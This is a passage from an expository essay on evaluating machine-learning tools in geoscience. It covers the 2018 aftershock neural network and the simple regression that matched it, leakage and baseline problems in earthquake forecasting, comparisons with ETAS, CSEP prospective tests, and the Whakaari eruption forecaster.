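Recording an interpretation before seeing the network's output prevents the network from influencing it. However, a network trained on the interpreter's picks reflects their judgement, so its agreement with the recorded answer is still weak evidence that the answer is right. A company could keep two networks, one trained on the interpreter's picks to finish the routine work and another that never receives them, for checking. Interpreters might also anchor on the answer they recorded, as they did on their first interpretations in Rankey and Mitchell's experiment.

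Another option is to show rival interpretations. The company in Salamoff's example could already do this, because several people had trained separate networks on the same area. Adding the results together shows where they overlap. Displaying them side by side would also show how they differ, for instance if two faults join in one version but not in another. But networks trained by different people can still share a mistake, so the alternatives need to come from different geological concepts as well as different people.

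A tool could also choose suggestions that test the expert's hypothesis. Liu and colleagues propose that a robot could detect when a scientist is collecting the data least likely to contradict a poorly fitting hypothesis, and explain why that is a weak strategy. The tool would then use its model of the expert to identify a bias instead of repeating it. The simplest version would reverse the rule for believers by sending them to the site with the largest discrepancy. This is less reliable when data are sparse. The software estimates strength at unmeasured sites from the measured ones, so a site where the hypothesis fails badly can appear to fit it if nobody has measured nearby.

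When a rival hypothesis exists, the tool can suggest the site where the two predictions differ most. On the simulated dune, both hypotheses predict weak sand at the dry crest, but only one predicts a peak in strength where the sand is slightly damp. Measurements in the damp sand could therefore help to choose between them, while ten more at the crest would not. The tool can only make such a suggestion if someone has already thought of the rival, and at White Sands nobody had until the robot's measurements revealed it. Some measurements should therefore still be taken at sites that no hypothesis gives a reason to choose.

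Experts may reject such suggestions more often, because the geoscientists at White Sands did not simply choose the sites that best served one objective. A developer who tuned the software to raise acceptance could remove the most useful advice. Researchers could use the dune experiment to check this by giving some experts suggestions that imitate their choices and others suggestions that test the hypothesis, then counting how many in each group reject the hypothesis when the data contradict it. Without any suggestions, 31 of the 53 experts with contradictory data rejected it.

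## The aftershock network and the two-parameter model that matched it

Earthquake forecasts are easier to check than seismic interpretations because they can be compared with where and when earthquakes actually happen. But a developer can still choose a comparison that makes a tool look more useful than it is. The best-known example is a neural network for forecasting where aftershocks occur, published in *Nature* in 2018. A formula with two fitted parameters soon matched its performance.

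Aftershocks are the earthquakes that follow a larger one, the mainshock. Seismologists have good empirical rules for how quickly they die away and how their number depends on the mainshock's size, but forecasting their locations is harder. The usual physical approach is to calculate how the mainshock changed the stress on nearby faults:

change in Coulomb stress = change in stress along the fault + friction × change in stress pulling the fault open.

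Aftershocks should be more common where this value rises. On a typical map, it rises in lobes beyond the ends of the rupture and falls in "stress shadows" along the rupture's sides.

### A network with 12 inputs

In *Deep learning of aftershock patterns following large earthquakes* (2018), DeVries, Viégas and colleagues, working at Harvard and Google, trained a neural network using 199 published models of how far faults had slipped in 118 mainshocks. They divided the ground around each rupture into cubes 5 kilometres on a side, out to 100 kilometres away and down to a depth of 50 kilometres. The network had to predict which cubes would contain at least one aftershock within a year.

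Six numbers describe the stress change in a cube. DeVries and colleagues gave the network the absolute values of these numbers and the negatives of those absolute values, for a total of 12 inputs. The network had six layers of 50 neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights and adds a constant, so the network had 650 adjustable numbers in the first layer, 2,550 in each of the next five and 51 in the output, or 13,451 in total.

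They trained the network on about 75% of the mainshocks, chosen at random, and tested it on the rest. Splitting by mainshock was a sensible precaution, because splitting the cubes at random would have put neighbouring cubes from the same aftershock sequence in both the training and test sets.

### What the area under the curve measures

The network gives each cube a score from 0 to 1, and a threshold turns the scores into yes-or-no forecasts. Two rates describe the result:

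true positive rate = aftershock cubes marked / all aftershock cubes

false positive rate = quiet cubes marked / all quiet cubes.

Lowering the threshold raises both rates. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the first rate against the second for every possible threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) equals the chance that a randomly chosen aftershock cube scores higher than a randomly chosen quiet one, so it is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a random one. Suppose two aftershock cubes score 0.9 and 0.4, and three quiet cubes score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The aftershock cube scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.83.

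On the test mainshocks, the network's AUC was 0.849, against 0.583 for Coulomb stress. The network ranked cubes much better, but its forecasts were still imprecise. At a threshold of 0.5, only 6% of the cubes it marked contained aftershocks, compared with 3% for Coulomb stress at its own threshold. Aftershock cubes are rare (1.8% of the training data), so even a modest false positive rate produces far more false alarms than hits.

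The scores also overstate the probability of an aftershock, because DeVries and colleagues trained the network on equal numbers of aftershock and quiet cubes. A balanced loss inflates the scores of fault networks in the same way. A score of 0.5 here corresponds to a probability of about 1.8%, yet DeVries and colleagues suggest interpreting the scores as probabilities. The AUC can't detect the inflation because it depends only on the order of the scores.

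Easy cases also raise the AUC. Few aftershocks occur far below a rupture, so any method that favours cubes near the fault raises its score by ranking the deep ones low. When the researchers left out cubes more than 5 kilometres below the deepest part of each rupture, the network's AUC fell to 0.833, and two simple stress formulas scored slightly higher, at 0.838.

### The same score from one neuron

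Arnaud Mignan and Marco Broccardo, at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Zurich, reran the network and then tried to simplify it. In *One neuron is more informative than a deep neural network* (2019), they report that a single neuron matched the network's performance. The neuron is a logistic regression, a standard statistical formula that turns a weighted sum into a score between 0 and 1. With the sum of the absolute stress changes as its only input, it has two fitted parameters.

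They then replaced the calculated stress with two simpler quantities, the distance r from the cube to the rupture and the average slip d on the fault, both in metres:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x = 10.18 − 2.32 log₁₀ r + 1.16 log₁₀ d.

If the fault slipped 1 metre, a cube 10 kilometres away scores 0.71 and one 50 kilometres away scores 0.33. With 5 metres of slip, the farther cube's score rises to 0.52. A seismologist can check these scores with a calculator and see why one cube scores higher than another.

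| Method | Fitted numbers | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Coulomb stress change | 0 | 0.583 |
| Largest change in shear stress | 0 | 0.847 |
| Neural network | 13,451 | 0.849 |
| Logistic regression on one stress measure | 2 | 0.85 |
| Logistic regression on distance and slip | 3 | 0.86 |

The shear-stress result comes from the original *Nature* study. Its abstract compared the network's AUC only with that of Coulomb stress, which made the gain 0.27. Against the largest change in shear stress, the gain was about 0.002. Mignan and Broccardo add that in 2017 most of the same team had already reported an AUC of about 0.85 for simple stress measures.

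The choice of inputs helps explain why the network added so little. In a later review, *Neural Network Applications in Earthquake Prediction (1994-2019)*, Mignan and Broccardo (2019) point out that removing the signs from the stress changes also removes the pattern of lobes and shadows. The remaining information is mostly distance from the rupture, scaled by how much the fault slipped.

This also weakens one of the study's physical conclusions. DeVries and colleagues noted that the network's forecast was inconsistent with well-defined stress shadows right beside the fault. But the network could not distinguish an increase in stress from a decrease, so it could hardly have learned a pattern that depends on the difference.

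Coulomb stress may have been an unfairly weak baseline, even though the researchers used whichever of four sign conventions worked best for each slip model. In *Forecasting aftershocks*, Mignan (2019) suggests that it could also have reached about 0.85 if the calculation had assumed that the mainshock released all the existing stress in the region. Mignan calls this speculation, and testing it would require a full rerun.

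### The leakage complaint and the replies

In *Stand Up for Best Practices*, Rajiv Shah (2019), then a data scientist at the software company DataRobot, reported that the network's AUC was much higher on the test data than on the training data. A model normally does better on the data it was fitted to, so Shah took this as a sign of data leakage. Shah also argued that nobody should use a six-layer network when a simpler model is just as accurate.

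Shah had sent the analysis to *Nature*, which declined to correct the paper because, it said, the researchers mainly wanted insight into the natural world and were less concerned with the algorithm's details. DeVries and her co-author Brendan Meade made a similar argument more sharply in a letter quoted in Synced's *Harvard & Google Seismic Paper Hit With Rebuttals* (2019). "We are earthquake scientists," they wrote, adding that they had achieved their goal of gaining insight into aftershock patterns.

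*Nature* published Mignan and Broccardo's criticism as *One neuron versus deep learning in aftershock prediction* (2019). Meade replied that the criticism was nothing new, because the original paper had already described how closely simpler models could approximate the network. Mignan told Synced that this reply ignored Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simpler of two equally good explanations.

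Shah identified a real warning sign, but it doesn't prove leakage. The test set contained hundreds of thousands of cubes but only about 30 independent mainshocks, and some mainshocks are much easier than others. The network's AUC was 0.956 for the 1995 Kobe earthquake and 0.765 for the 1999 Chi-Chi earthquake in Taiwan. The random quarter of mainshocks used for testing could have been easier than the rest.

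Leakage was still possible despite the split by mainshock. If two mainshocks strike close together within a year, the same aftershocks can count for both, and one mainshock may be in the training set while the other is in the test set. But leakage probably explains little of the score, because logistic regression did just as well on the same test, and a model with two or three fitted numbers cannot memorise leaked examples.

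The defence that the study was about insight is weaker, because the abstract also promised improved forecasts, and the physical insight depended on the network having learned something that simpler methods missed. Meade was right that the paper had reported the simple stress measures, but the value of those measures removes the reason to use the network.

The study establishes that several simple quantities rank aftershock locations much better than Coulomb stress as the researchers calculated it. It doesn't show that deep learning improves the forecast, or that stress controls the pattern, since distance and slip work equally well. DeVries had told AFP that the work was "a motivating beginning, rather than an ending" (*OK computer*, 2018).

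Readers can rarely detect leakage from a published paper. *(Ir)Reproducible Machine Learning* describes a check of 12 papers on predicting civil war that had shared their code and data. Four had errors, all forms of leakage, and these were exactly the four that claimed machine learning beat logistic regression. None of the errors could be found by reading the papers. An auditor therefore needs the code and the exact split between training and test data. For tools such as mineral maps, the auditor also needs a split by location, because neighbouring sites resemble each other.

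### Which baseline a forecaster needs

Agencies have used statistical rules to issue aftershock forecasts for decades. To decide whether to adopt a new model, they need to know whether it outperforms those rules, which a comparison with Coulomb stress alone couldn't show.

Missing or weak baselines are common in this field. Mignan and Broccardo reviewed 77 articles from 1994 to 2019 that used neural networks to predict earthquakes. Nearly all claimed positive results, but only 47% compared the network with any baseline. Of those, 78% compared it mostly with other machine-learning methods, which the researchers may not have tuned as carefully as their own network. The other 22%, about eight articles, used a baseline such as randomised data or a Poisson model.

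A Poisson model assumes that earthquakes occur independently at a constant average rate, so it gives the day after a magnitude 7 earthquake the same forecast as any other day. Because real earthquakes cluster, a network can easily beat this baseline just by learning that days with many earthquakes tend to follow one another, which seismologists already know.

Small test sets make the problem worse. Many of the studies used the R-score, which is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. One of the most cited studies reported a perfect score of 1 for earthquakes of magnitude 7 and above, but its test set contained only two such earthquakes. Mignan and Broccardo simulated earthquakes with no warning signals to see what scores chance could produce. They forecast these earthquakes using only the usual ratio of small earthquakes to large ones. With ten simulations per test, the R-score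 could range from −0.4 to 1. They note that this doesn't prove the published networks useless, but an R-score from such a small test is poor evidence that they work.

### How ETAS works

The standard baseline is the Epidemic-Type Aftershock Sequence model, or ETAS, in which every earthquake raises the rate of later ones. The expected rate at time t is

λ(t) = μ + sum over earlier earthquakes of K × e^(α(m − m₀)) × (t − tᵢ + c)^(−p).

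Here μ is the background rate, m and tᵢ are the magnitude and time of each earlier earthquake, and m₀ is the smallest magnitude counted. K and α set how many aftershocks an earthquake triggers, while c and p set how quickly they die away.

Mignan and Broccardo used K = 0.08, α = 2.04, m₀ = 3, c = 0.011 days and p = 1.08 in their simulations. With these values, a magnitude 6 earthquake raises the rate by about 36 earthquakes a day after one day, and by about 3 a day after ten days. A magnitude 5 earthquake raises it by about 5 a day after one day. Each aftershock adds its own term to the sum, so one large aftershock can restart the sequence.

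For maps, ETAS also reduces each earthquake's influence with distance. Stockman, Lawson and Werner (2024), in *EarthquakeNPP*, use a version with nine fitted parameters and report that agencies in California, New Zealand, Italy, Japan and Switzerland have adopted ETAS for forecasting. ETAS has well-known weaknesses. It cannot represent an earthquake that makes later ones less likely, and it usually spreads aftershocks in a circle, although real ones tend to line up along faults. Neural networks might be able to learn these patterns.

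### Neural models against ETAS

In EarthquakeNPP, Stockman and colleagues tested five neural models whose developers had claimed success at earthquake forecasting but had never compared them with ETAS. They trained the models on Californian earthquakes and tested them on later ones, using data from 1971 to 2021. None of the five outperformed ETAS overall.

For three of the models, the researchers could calculate the log-likelihood, a score that is higher when a model gave more probability to what happened. Some came close to ETAS on the timing of earthquakes, and occasionally did slightly better, but ETAS was always better on location. The neural models did relatively well in quiet periods, when the background rate drifted in ways ETAS does not account for. They did worst after large earthquakes, when people most need a forecast.

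The comparison doesn't rule out better neural models. None of the five used the magnitudes of past earthquakes, and two took only the latest 20 events as input, so a long run of small aftershocks could leave the mainshock out. ETAS uses every earlier earthquake and its magnitude. Two earlier neural models that forecast only timing, one of which included magnitudes, had moderately outperformed a timing-only version of ETAS.

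Stockman and colleagues also found an example of how a test can inflate scores. An earlier benchmark split earthquakes in Japan from 1990 to 2020 into month-long periods and alternated them between training and testing. A model tested on March might already have trained on April, which contained the aftershocks of March's earthquakes. The benchmark also excluded November 2010 to December 2011 as an outlier, which removed the magnitude 9.0 Tohoku earthquake, the largest ever recorded in Japan.

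When Stockman and colleagues put the data in chronological order and restored the missing months, the scores collapsed. They measured information gain, the average improvement in log-likelihood per earthquake over a constant-rate Poisson model:

| Version of the Japanese data | NSTPP | DeepSTPP | AutoSTPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original benchmark | 11.26 | 11.77 | 12.16 |
| Corrected version | 1.99 | 2.95 | 2.76 |

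The scale is logarithmic, so a gain of 11.77 means the model gave a typical earthquake about 130,000 times the probability density that the Poisson model did, while a gain of 2.95 means about 19 times. The correction changed two things, and the table doesn't separate how much of the fall came from leakage and how much from Tohoku.

Results on EPBench, a 2025 benchmark, are more favourable to neural models, which do better on false alarms. That measure is useful only alongside the number of missed earthquakes, because a model can avoid all false alarms by never raising an alarm.

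*Scaling-law-informed neural point processes for earthquake sequence forecasting* (2026) notes that purely neural models do not consistently beat ETAS, and proposes building ETAS's triggering rules into a neural network. Stockman and colleagues had recommended much the same.

### A forecaster rechecks a network

In *Evaluating Neural Probabilistic Forecasts of Sparse Earthquake Counts*, Igilik (2026) re-examined and corrected their own earlier work on a neural network that forecasts the weekly number of earthquakes in 17 large grid cells across the Tian Shan and Pamir mountains of Central Asia.

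The network had a 6.6% lower error than a linear model and beat it in all five test years. But the network could learn a separate activity level for each cell, which the linear model could not. When Igilik gave the linear model one extra constant per cell, the network's advantage fell to 3.4% and was no longer statistically significant.

Even that remainder came from one week in one cell. The cell had recorded no earthquakes of magnitude 4.5 or more from 2010 to 2019, so the linear model's forecast there was practically zero. Then two occurred in one week of April 2020, and the linear model's penalty was huge. Without that one entry out of 4,420, the network was 0.7% worse than the linear model. The network also did no better than ETAS.

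The recheck found a fault in ETAS too, at least in the simple version Igilik used, which treated each cell separately. During the 144-week test, six cell-weeks had three or more earthquakes, but ETAS with Poisson counts expected only 0.72. The Poisson distribution forces the variance to equal the average, μ, so it makes busy weeks look too unlikely. Igilik replaced it with a distribution whose variance is

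μ + aμ²,

where a is one extra fitted number. The expected number of busy cell-weeks rose to 4.45, which is consistent with six. A forecaster could make this repair without a neural network.

Six cell-weeks are very little evidence, so Igilik ran a further test on earthquakes from 2024 to September 2026, using models fitted only to data up to 2023. The Poisson forecasts failed again, and all but one of the models with the extra parameter passed. Igilik also reported that three predictions written down before this test were wrong. Few studies report such failures, though they help readers judge how far to trust the successes.

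### Forecasts lodged in advance

Igilik organised this test alone. The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP) runs similar experiments for the whole field, on past and future earthquakes in several countries. In its prospective experiments, modellers submit their forecasts in advance, and CSEP scores them all by the same rules.

This works well as an audit method because it doesn't depend on trusting the developer. Future earthquakes cannot leak into the training data. After seeing the results, nobody can drop a poorly forecast sequence as an outlier, pick the threshold that gives the best score or switch to a weaker baseline. An auditor needs only the dated forecast, the agreed rules and the earthquake catalogue, even if the model is too complex to inspect.

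For short-term forecasts, a model typically simulates the next 24 hours thousands of times. CSEP's number test compares the actual number of earthquakes with the simulated numbers, and the forecast fails if the actual number is too high or too low relative to them. Other tests do the same for locations and magnitudes. With the usual cut-off, a perfect model should pass on about 95% of days.

Stockman and colleagues applied these tests to past data, using 10,000 simulations a day, for ETAS and the two neural models that could simulate quickly enough. These are the shares of days on which each passed the number test:

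| Californian dataset | ETAS | SMASH | DSTPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole state | 95.8% | 86.2% | 86.7% |
| Southern California | 92.6% | 69.6% | 27.4% |
| San Jacinto fault, 2016–2017 | 95.4% | 81.7% | 85.7% |
| Salton Sea | 93.6% | 75.8% | 87.7% |
| San Jacinto fault, 2017–2020 | 88.3% | 69.3% | 0.5% |

ETAS had the highest pass rate throughout, but the paper's claim that it was best on every measure is slightly overstated. If a model is well calibrated, each day's actual earthquake count should be equally likely to fall at any rank among the simulated counts. By this measure, DSTPP did better than ETAS in three of the five datasets.

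A high pass rate can also hide failures on the most important days. All three models performed poorly on the busiest days, and all at first forecast too few aftershocks after the magnitude 7.2 El Mayor–Cucapah earthquake of 2010. Quiet days greatly outnumber busy ones, so these failures barely affect the average. An agency choosing a model should ask for separate results for the days after large earthquakes.

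A forecast can also pass without being informative. A model that issued the same long-run range of daily counts every day would pass about 95% of the time but never indicate that tomorrow was more dangerous than today. Forecasters therefore need to compare a model directly with ETAS, using a measure such as information gain, as well as check its pass rates.

The main drawback of prospective testing is that it takes a long time. CSEP's experiment in Italy ran for a decade, and a region may go that long without the kind of large earthquake a new model is meant to help with. Eruptions at a single volcano can be even rarer, so the prospective test of an eruption model in the next section is unusual.

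## Forecasting eruptions at Whakaari

Whakaari, or White Island, is a volcano about 48 kilometres off New Zealand's North Island. It erupted at 2:11 p.m. on 9 December 2019, while 47 tourists and guides were on the island. The eruption killed 22 people and injured 25, according to Xinhua's *New Zealand raises volcanic alert after White Island ash eruption* (2026).

Within months, researchers at the University of Auckland had built a program to warn of such eruptions, and in February 2020 they began running it live. A week before the eruption, the experts who monitor the volcano had given their own figure for the risk, which can be compared with the program's.

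### An alert level and a survey

GNS Science, now part of Earth Sciences New Zealand, monitored Whakaari. Its volcano monitoring group reviews each volcano's alert level at least once a week and usually settles it by a vote. Level 0 means no unrest, level 1 minor unrest and level 2 moderate to heightened unrest. Levels 3 to 5 are for eruptions of increasing size. The level "is not a forecast of future activity", according to a GeoNet bulletin. The group raised Whakaari to level 2 about three weeks before the eruption and could not raise it further, because level 3 requires an eruption in progress.

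*Automated Eruption Forecasting at Frequently Active Volcanoes Using Bayesian Networks* (2022) describes the separate survey that produces the forecast. At least eight members of the group each email a best guess, a minimum and a maximum to a moderator, who alone knows who took part. This gives some protection against what happened in Polson and Curtis's exercise, where a group moved towards one member's opinion, although the scientists still discuss the volcano together beforehand. At level 2 they repeat the survey every four weeks. The agency uses the result to decide whether its staff can safely visit.

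On 2 December 2019, the surveyed experts estimated an 8–14% chance of an eruption in the next four weeks. The range runs from the 50th to the 84th percentile of their answers, so half said 8% or less and about one in six said more than 14%.

Whether that is high depends on how often Whakaari erupts anyway. It had six explosive eruptions between January 2011 and early November 2019, a span of 1,617 periods of 48 hours. That is a base rate of 6 / 1,617, or 0.37% per 48 hours. Four weeks contain 14 such periods, so the chance of at least one eruption is

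1 − (1 − 0.0037)¹⁴ = 5.1%.

The experts' figure was therefore about 1.6 to 2.8 times the base rate. But the survey asked only about eruptions that reach beyond the vent area, which are rarer. An earlier count found four of these between 2001 and mid-2018, or about 1.8% per four weeks, and the experts' figure was four to eight times that rate. They had recognised the danger, but a four-weekly survey was too infrequent to capture a signal that appeared the night before the eruption.

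### From tremor to a score

In *Automatic precursor recognition and real-time forecasting of sudden explosive volcanic eruptions*, Dempsey, Cronin and colleagues (2020) looked for signs of coming eruptions in volcanic tremor, continuous shaking that moving gas, water and magma can cause. They used nine years of data from one seismometer about a kilometre from the vents. Their software averaged the shaking over 10-minute intervals and produced four series, three for its strength in different frequency bands and one for a ratio between two of the bands.

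They cut the record into 48-hour windows starting 12 hours apart and calculated 706 features of each series. A feature is one number that summarises the window, such as the average, the maximum or the strength of a four-hour cycle. They labelled a window 1 if an eruption followed within 48 hours and 0 if not.

Most features carry no useful information. A standard 5% significance test on about 2,800 features would pass roughly 140 by chance, so the researchers used a stricter cut-off that allows for the number of tests. The four-hour cycle, which was strong before most of the eruptions, was one of the features that passed. The researchers suggest it reflects hot fluids from the magma entering the water-filled rock under the vent.

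The remaining features went into a random forest, which is a collection of decision trees. Each tree works through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the four-hour cycle is above a certain strength, and then predicts "eruption" or "no eruption". The forest had 100 trees, each trained on the same pre-eruption windows and a different random sample of quiet ones. The score is the share of trees that predict an eruption, and the program updates it every 10 minutes. The program raises an alert when the score passes a threshold of 0.8 and cancels it once the score has been below the threshold for 48 hours.

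As with the aftershock network, training on equal numbers of pre-eruption and quiet windows inflates the score, so a score of 0.8 does not mean an 80% chance of an eruption. The forest also had very little to learn from, because only about four windows precede each eruption and they overlap so much that they are almost one example.

### Five of seven eruptions

Dempsey and colleagues first ran a pseudo-prospective test on a record of seven eruptions in five eruptive periods. They withheld one period at a time, selected features and trained the forest on the rest, and then used it to forecast the withheld period.

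At the 0.8 threshold, the forecasting program gave warning of five of the seven eruptions, 7 to 75 hours ahead. For the 2019 eruption, the alert would have come 17 hours ahead, at about nine o'clock the previous evening. The program missed the second of three eruptions in October 2013 and the April 2016 eruption.

The team later counted 12 false alarms for each true one. The original figures give a slightly lower ratio of about 11 to one, with eruptions in five of the 58 alerts. An alert meant about a 1 in 12 chance of an eruption. Each alert lasted about five days, and the University of Auckland's *Eruption alert system would have given 16 hours' warning at Whakaari* (2020) estimated that acting on them would close the island for about a month a year.

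The 2016 eruption seems to have had a different cause. Rising magmatic fluid probably drove most of the others, whereas this one released steam trapped under a mineral seal, with little tremor beforehand. The experts had no clear warning either, and the alert level was 1 at the time. *Seismic precursors to the Whakaari 2019 phreatic eruption are transferable* describes a slower signal in the ratio between seismic frequency bands that recurred before Whakaari's eruptions. It builds over weeks, so a program that looks back only 48 hours can easily miss it.

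Withholding one eruptive period at a time still leaves later data in the training set. To forecast the 2012 eruption, for instance, the forest was trained on eruptions from 2013 to 2019. Dempsey and colleagues therefore also trained models using only data from before each eruptive period. These models anticipated the October 2013 and December 2019 periods, but a model whose training data included only the 2012 eruption missed the one in August 2013.

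They also showed that a bad test can produce good results. They picked two features by hand and tuned a rule's thresholds on the whole record, leaving no unseen data to test it on. The last row below shows this rule, and the third row shows a later version of the forecaster.

| Forecaster and threshold | Eruptions anticipated | Days under alert per year | Chance of eruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 0.80 | 5 of 7 | 31 | 8.6% per alert |
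| Original, 0.93 | 4 of 7 | 9 | 15% per alert |
| Improved, 0.88 | 6 of 7 | 14 | 8.1% per 48 hours of alert |
| Two features, tuned on the answers | 6 of 7 | 6 | 50% per alert |

Dempsey and colleagues expected the hand-tuned rule, which looks best by far, to do very poorly on new data because they had fitted it to the same eruptions it was supposed to forecast. The 8.6% and 8.1% are also less similar than they look. The original model's alerts covered about 140 periods of 48 hours, so its chance per 48 hours was only about 3.6%.

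In the first two rows, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.93 cuts the time under alert by more than two-thirds but misses one more eruption. Ardid, Dempsey and Cronin (2026), in *Integrating Transfer Learning and Socio-Economic Value Metrics to Improve Eruption Forecasting*, compared the cost of false alarms with the losses from missed eruptions. They found that forecasts are most valuable when the threshold minimises missed eruptions, even if this lowers overall accuracy. Setting the threshold this way is reasonable when a false alarm means a few cancelled tours and a missed eruption means deaths, but it assumes that people will still act on an alarm after twelve false ones.

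### Eighteen months of live forecasts

Starting in February 2020, a cloud server downloaded new data every 10 minutes, calculated the score and emailed the researchers if it passed the threshold. The University of Auckland's *Develop short-term eruption warning systems for Whakaari and other volcanoes* describes a web portal where selected scientists could see the current state. The researchers assessed the results up to August 2021.

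Whakaari did not erupt in those 18 months, and the program raised three false alarms:

- In August 2020, a swarm of earthquakes 85 kilometres to the north, together with a burst of tremor at the volcano, pushed the score over the threshold.
- In September 2020, a magnitude 4.8 earthquake from the same area was followed by low-level tremor, and the score rose again.
- In March 2021, three very large earthquakes struck along the plate boundary to the north-east, the largest of magnitude 8.1.

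A seismologist can recognise a distant earthquake from the shape of its waves and its position in the earthquake catalogue. The program detected only the increase in shaking. Because the score climbed over several hours each time, the researchers could work out the cause before the alarm went off. Experts can carry out a check like this because they have independent evidence and enough time.

The live test measured false alarms but could not show whether the program catches eruptions. The number of false alarms depends on the definition of an eruption, which excluded a series of small steam explosions in December 2020 because the monitoring scientists considered them normal for the volcano. The test produced three false alarms, fewer than the historical rate of about six a year, though the historical record may include more restless periods.

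Whakaari had five eruptive periods in nine years. At that rate, an 18-month test of the program had a more than 40% chance of including none, and the test would have had to run for more than five years to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

### A filter, and whether it restarts the test

The researchers then added a filter for earthquakes. In each 10-minute block, the software looks for a spike more than 3.2 standard deviations above the average. If it finds one, it ignores 150 seconds of data, starting 15 seconds before the peak, and averages the rest. Suppose an earthquake makes the ground shake ten times harder than usual for those 150 seconds. Left in, it would raise the 10-minute average to

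(450 × 1 + 150 × 10) / 600 = 3.25 times normal.

For longer earthquakes, the software takes the lower of two neighbouring 10-minute values. The filter cannot remove two earthquakes in quick succession, and it may also remove earthquakes inside the volcano that would have been a useful warning. The team considered using the official earthquake catalogue instead, but this would have added a delay and made the program depend on another system.

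The researchers also rescaled the four series so that none would dominate, and retrained the model after the first eruption in a sequence. Retraining takes less than an hour, and in October 2013 the second eruption came 4.5 days after the first. The original program had missed the second eruption, but the retrained model anticipated both later eruptions.

With these changes, the forecaster caught six of the seven eruptions in pseudo-prospective tests and no longer raised the three false alarms from the live test. Eliminating those alarms is weak evidence that the new version will raise fewer in future, because the researchers designed the filter after seeing what had caused them.

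Whitehead, Bebbington and colleagues (2022), in *An initial assessment of short-term eruption forecasting options in New Zealand*, argued that improving a machine-learning model after a live test means restarting the test. Otherwise, developers could keep correcting past failures without ever testing the revised model on new events. But at Whakaari a restart takes years, and requiring a test of every new version before use would rule out retraining during an eruption sequence. They acknowledged that using retraining in practice would mean forgoing the restart.

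Retraining can follow a rule written down in advance, so a live test can assess the rule along with the model. A person added the filter in response to a particular failure, so the case for restarting the test after that change is much stronger. The old version could also easily keep running beside the new one, since a forecast takes less than a minute on a desktop computer.

Whitehead and colleagues did not say whether expert methods should meet the same standard. A panel of scientists also learns from each eruption, and its membership changes, but nobody restarts its forecasting record when this happens. The agency doesn't routinely publish the survey results, so outsiders cannot check the panel's long-term record.

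### Turning a score into a probability

The researchers tried two ways to convert the score into a probability. The simpler one uses one probability during warnings and another at all other times. With a threshold of 0.88, warnings covered 124 days of the record before the 2019 eruption, or 62 periods of 48 hours, and five eruptions occurred during them. The chance of an eruption in 48 hours was therefore 5 / 62 = 8.1% during a warning. Only one eruption occurred in the remaining 3,109 or so days, so the chance in 48 hours was 0.064% at other times.

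An 8.1% chance of an eruption during a warning means that one has about a 1 in 590 chance of starting in any given hour a visitor spends on the island, compared with 1 in 75,000 at other times. Both hourly figures assume that the risk is spread evenly within each period.

The second method calibrates the whole range of scores by checking what followed each one in the past. A score of 0.85 occurred 203 times, and an eruption followed within 48 hours in 11 of those cases, so

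probability = 11 / 203 = 5.4%.

The researchers repeated this for all scores and fitted a curve that never falls as the score rises. It gave probabilities of 0.01% for a score of 0, about 4% for scores above 0.75 and 80% for scores above 0.98. They calibrated on forecasts for eruptions that the forest had not trained on, and left the 2019 eruption out of both training and calibration.

The numbers look more precise than they are. The program produces a score every 10 minutes, so the 203 cases cover only 34 hours and the 11 successes less than two. All 11 successes could have come before the same eruption. The whole curve is based on six eruptions, and the next one could change the 80% at the top a great deal.

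These are the forecasts for the week before the 2019 eruption, all converted to 48 hours:

| Forecast | Chance of eruption in 48 hours |
|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.37% |
| Experts, 2 December | 0.6–1.1% |
| Calibrated model, 2 December | about 2.5% |
| Calibrated model, last four days | 2–4% |
| Two-value warning system, last 16 hours | 8.1% |

The models gave higher figures than the experts, but the comparison isn't quite fair. The experts were forecasting a narrower class of eruption and had no hindsight, while the researchers designed the models after the eruption. The researchers describe the 4% as 400 times normal, but they are comparing it with the model's lowest value, 0.01%. The 4% is only about 11 times the base rate.

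One eruption cannot show which forecast was best calibrated, since events given a 3% chance should still happen sometimes. The researchers therefore scored every forecast from 2011 to November 2019. A forecast that gave an eruption probability p scored ln p if an eruption followed and ln(1 − p) if not. They scaled the average score so that the base rate scored 0 and a perfect forecast scored 1. The warning system scored 0.12 and the calibrated model 0.21, so using the tremor data improved on the base rate in both cases, but only modestly.

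The experts did worse after the eruption than before it. From 11 to 14 December, while recovery teams needed to reach the island, they put the chance of another explosive eruption at 40–60% per day, but none occurred. If the chance had been 50% each day, the probability of four days without an eruption would have been about 6%, so the estimates were probably too high. Over 2 to 18 December, the survey's estimates scored worse than the base rate.

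The experts had good reason to be cautious because the tremor was extremely strong, magma seemed to be near the surface and lives depended on their answer. The researchers suggest that experts in this position should express their caution in the upper estimate and keep the lower one realistic.

The calibrated model's forecast never went above 4% in those days and scored better than the base rate, but this was partly luck. The model did not respond to the four days of strong tremor, and its forecast fell because the earlier signals had passed out of its 48-hour window. If a second eruption had followed, the experts would have looked right and the model would have given almost no warning.

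### An island without instruments

After the 2019 eruption, technicians could not return to Whakaari to maintain the equipment. The seismometer that fed the forecaster was unreliable from the end of 2021. An agency scientist quoted in News Wire's *White Island erupting ash as New Zealand volcano alert rises to 3* (2026) said that almost nothing on the island was transmitting by the end of 2022. A second seismometer that could have served as a backup was also on the island.

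In September 2022, the monitoring group raised the alert level from 1 to 2 because it had lost its live data and could no longer tell the two levels apart. GeoNet's *Whakaari/White Island* (2022) explained that the change was not a response to any observed increase in activity. 1XX's *No Eruption Detected at Whakaari, But Volcano Remains at Alert Level 2* (2026) reports that the group has since made level 2 the minimum until monitoring on the island resumes. Level 2 at Whakaari can therefore mean either heightened unrest or a lack of data.

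The volcano has meanwhile become more active. 1XX's *Whakaari Keeps Rumbling as Two-Year Eruption Cycle Continues* describes an episode of weak eruptions and ash emissions that began in May 2024. The episode would have been a chance to test the forecaster during unrest, but the forecaster had no tremor input.

The limits of remote monitoring were apparent again in October 2026. A bulletin on 19 October kept the alert level at 2 and reported that emissions seemed to be easing. A flight the next day found continuous ash, and the group raised the level to 3 on 21 October, according to News Wire. SunLive's *Alert level lowered as Whakaari eruption ends* (2026) reports that the level returned to 2 on 2 November, when the island still had no working instruments.

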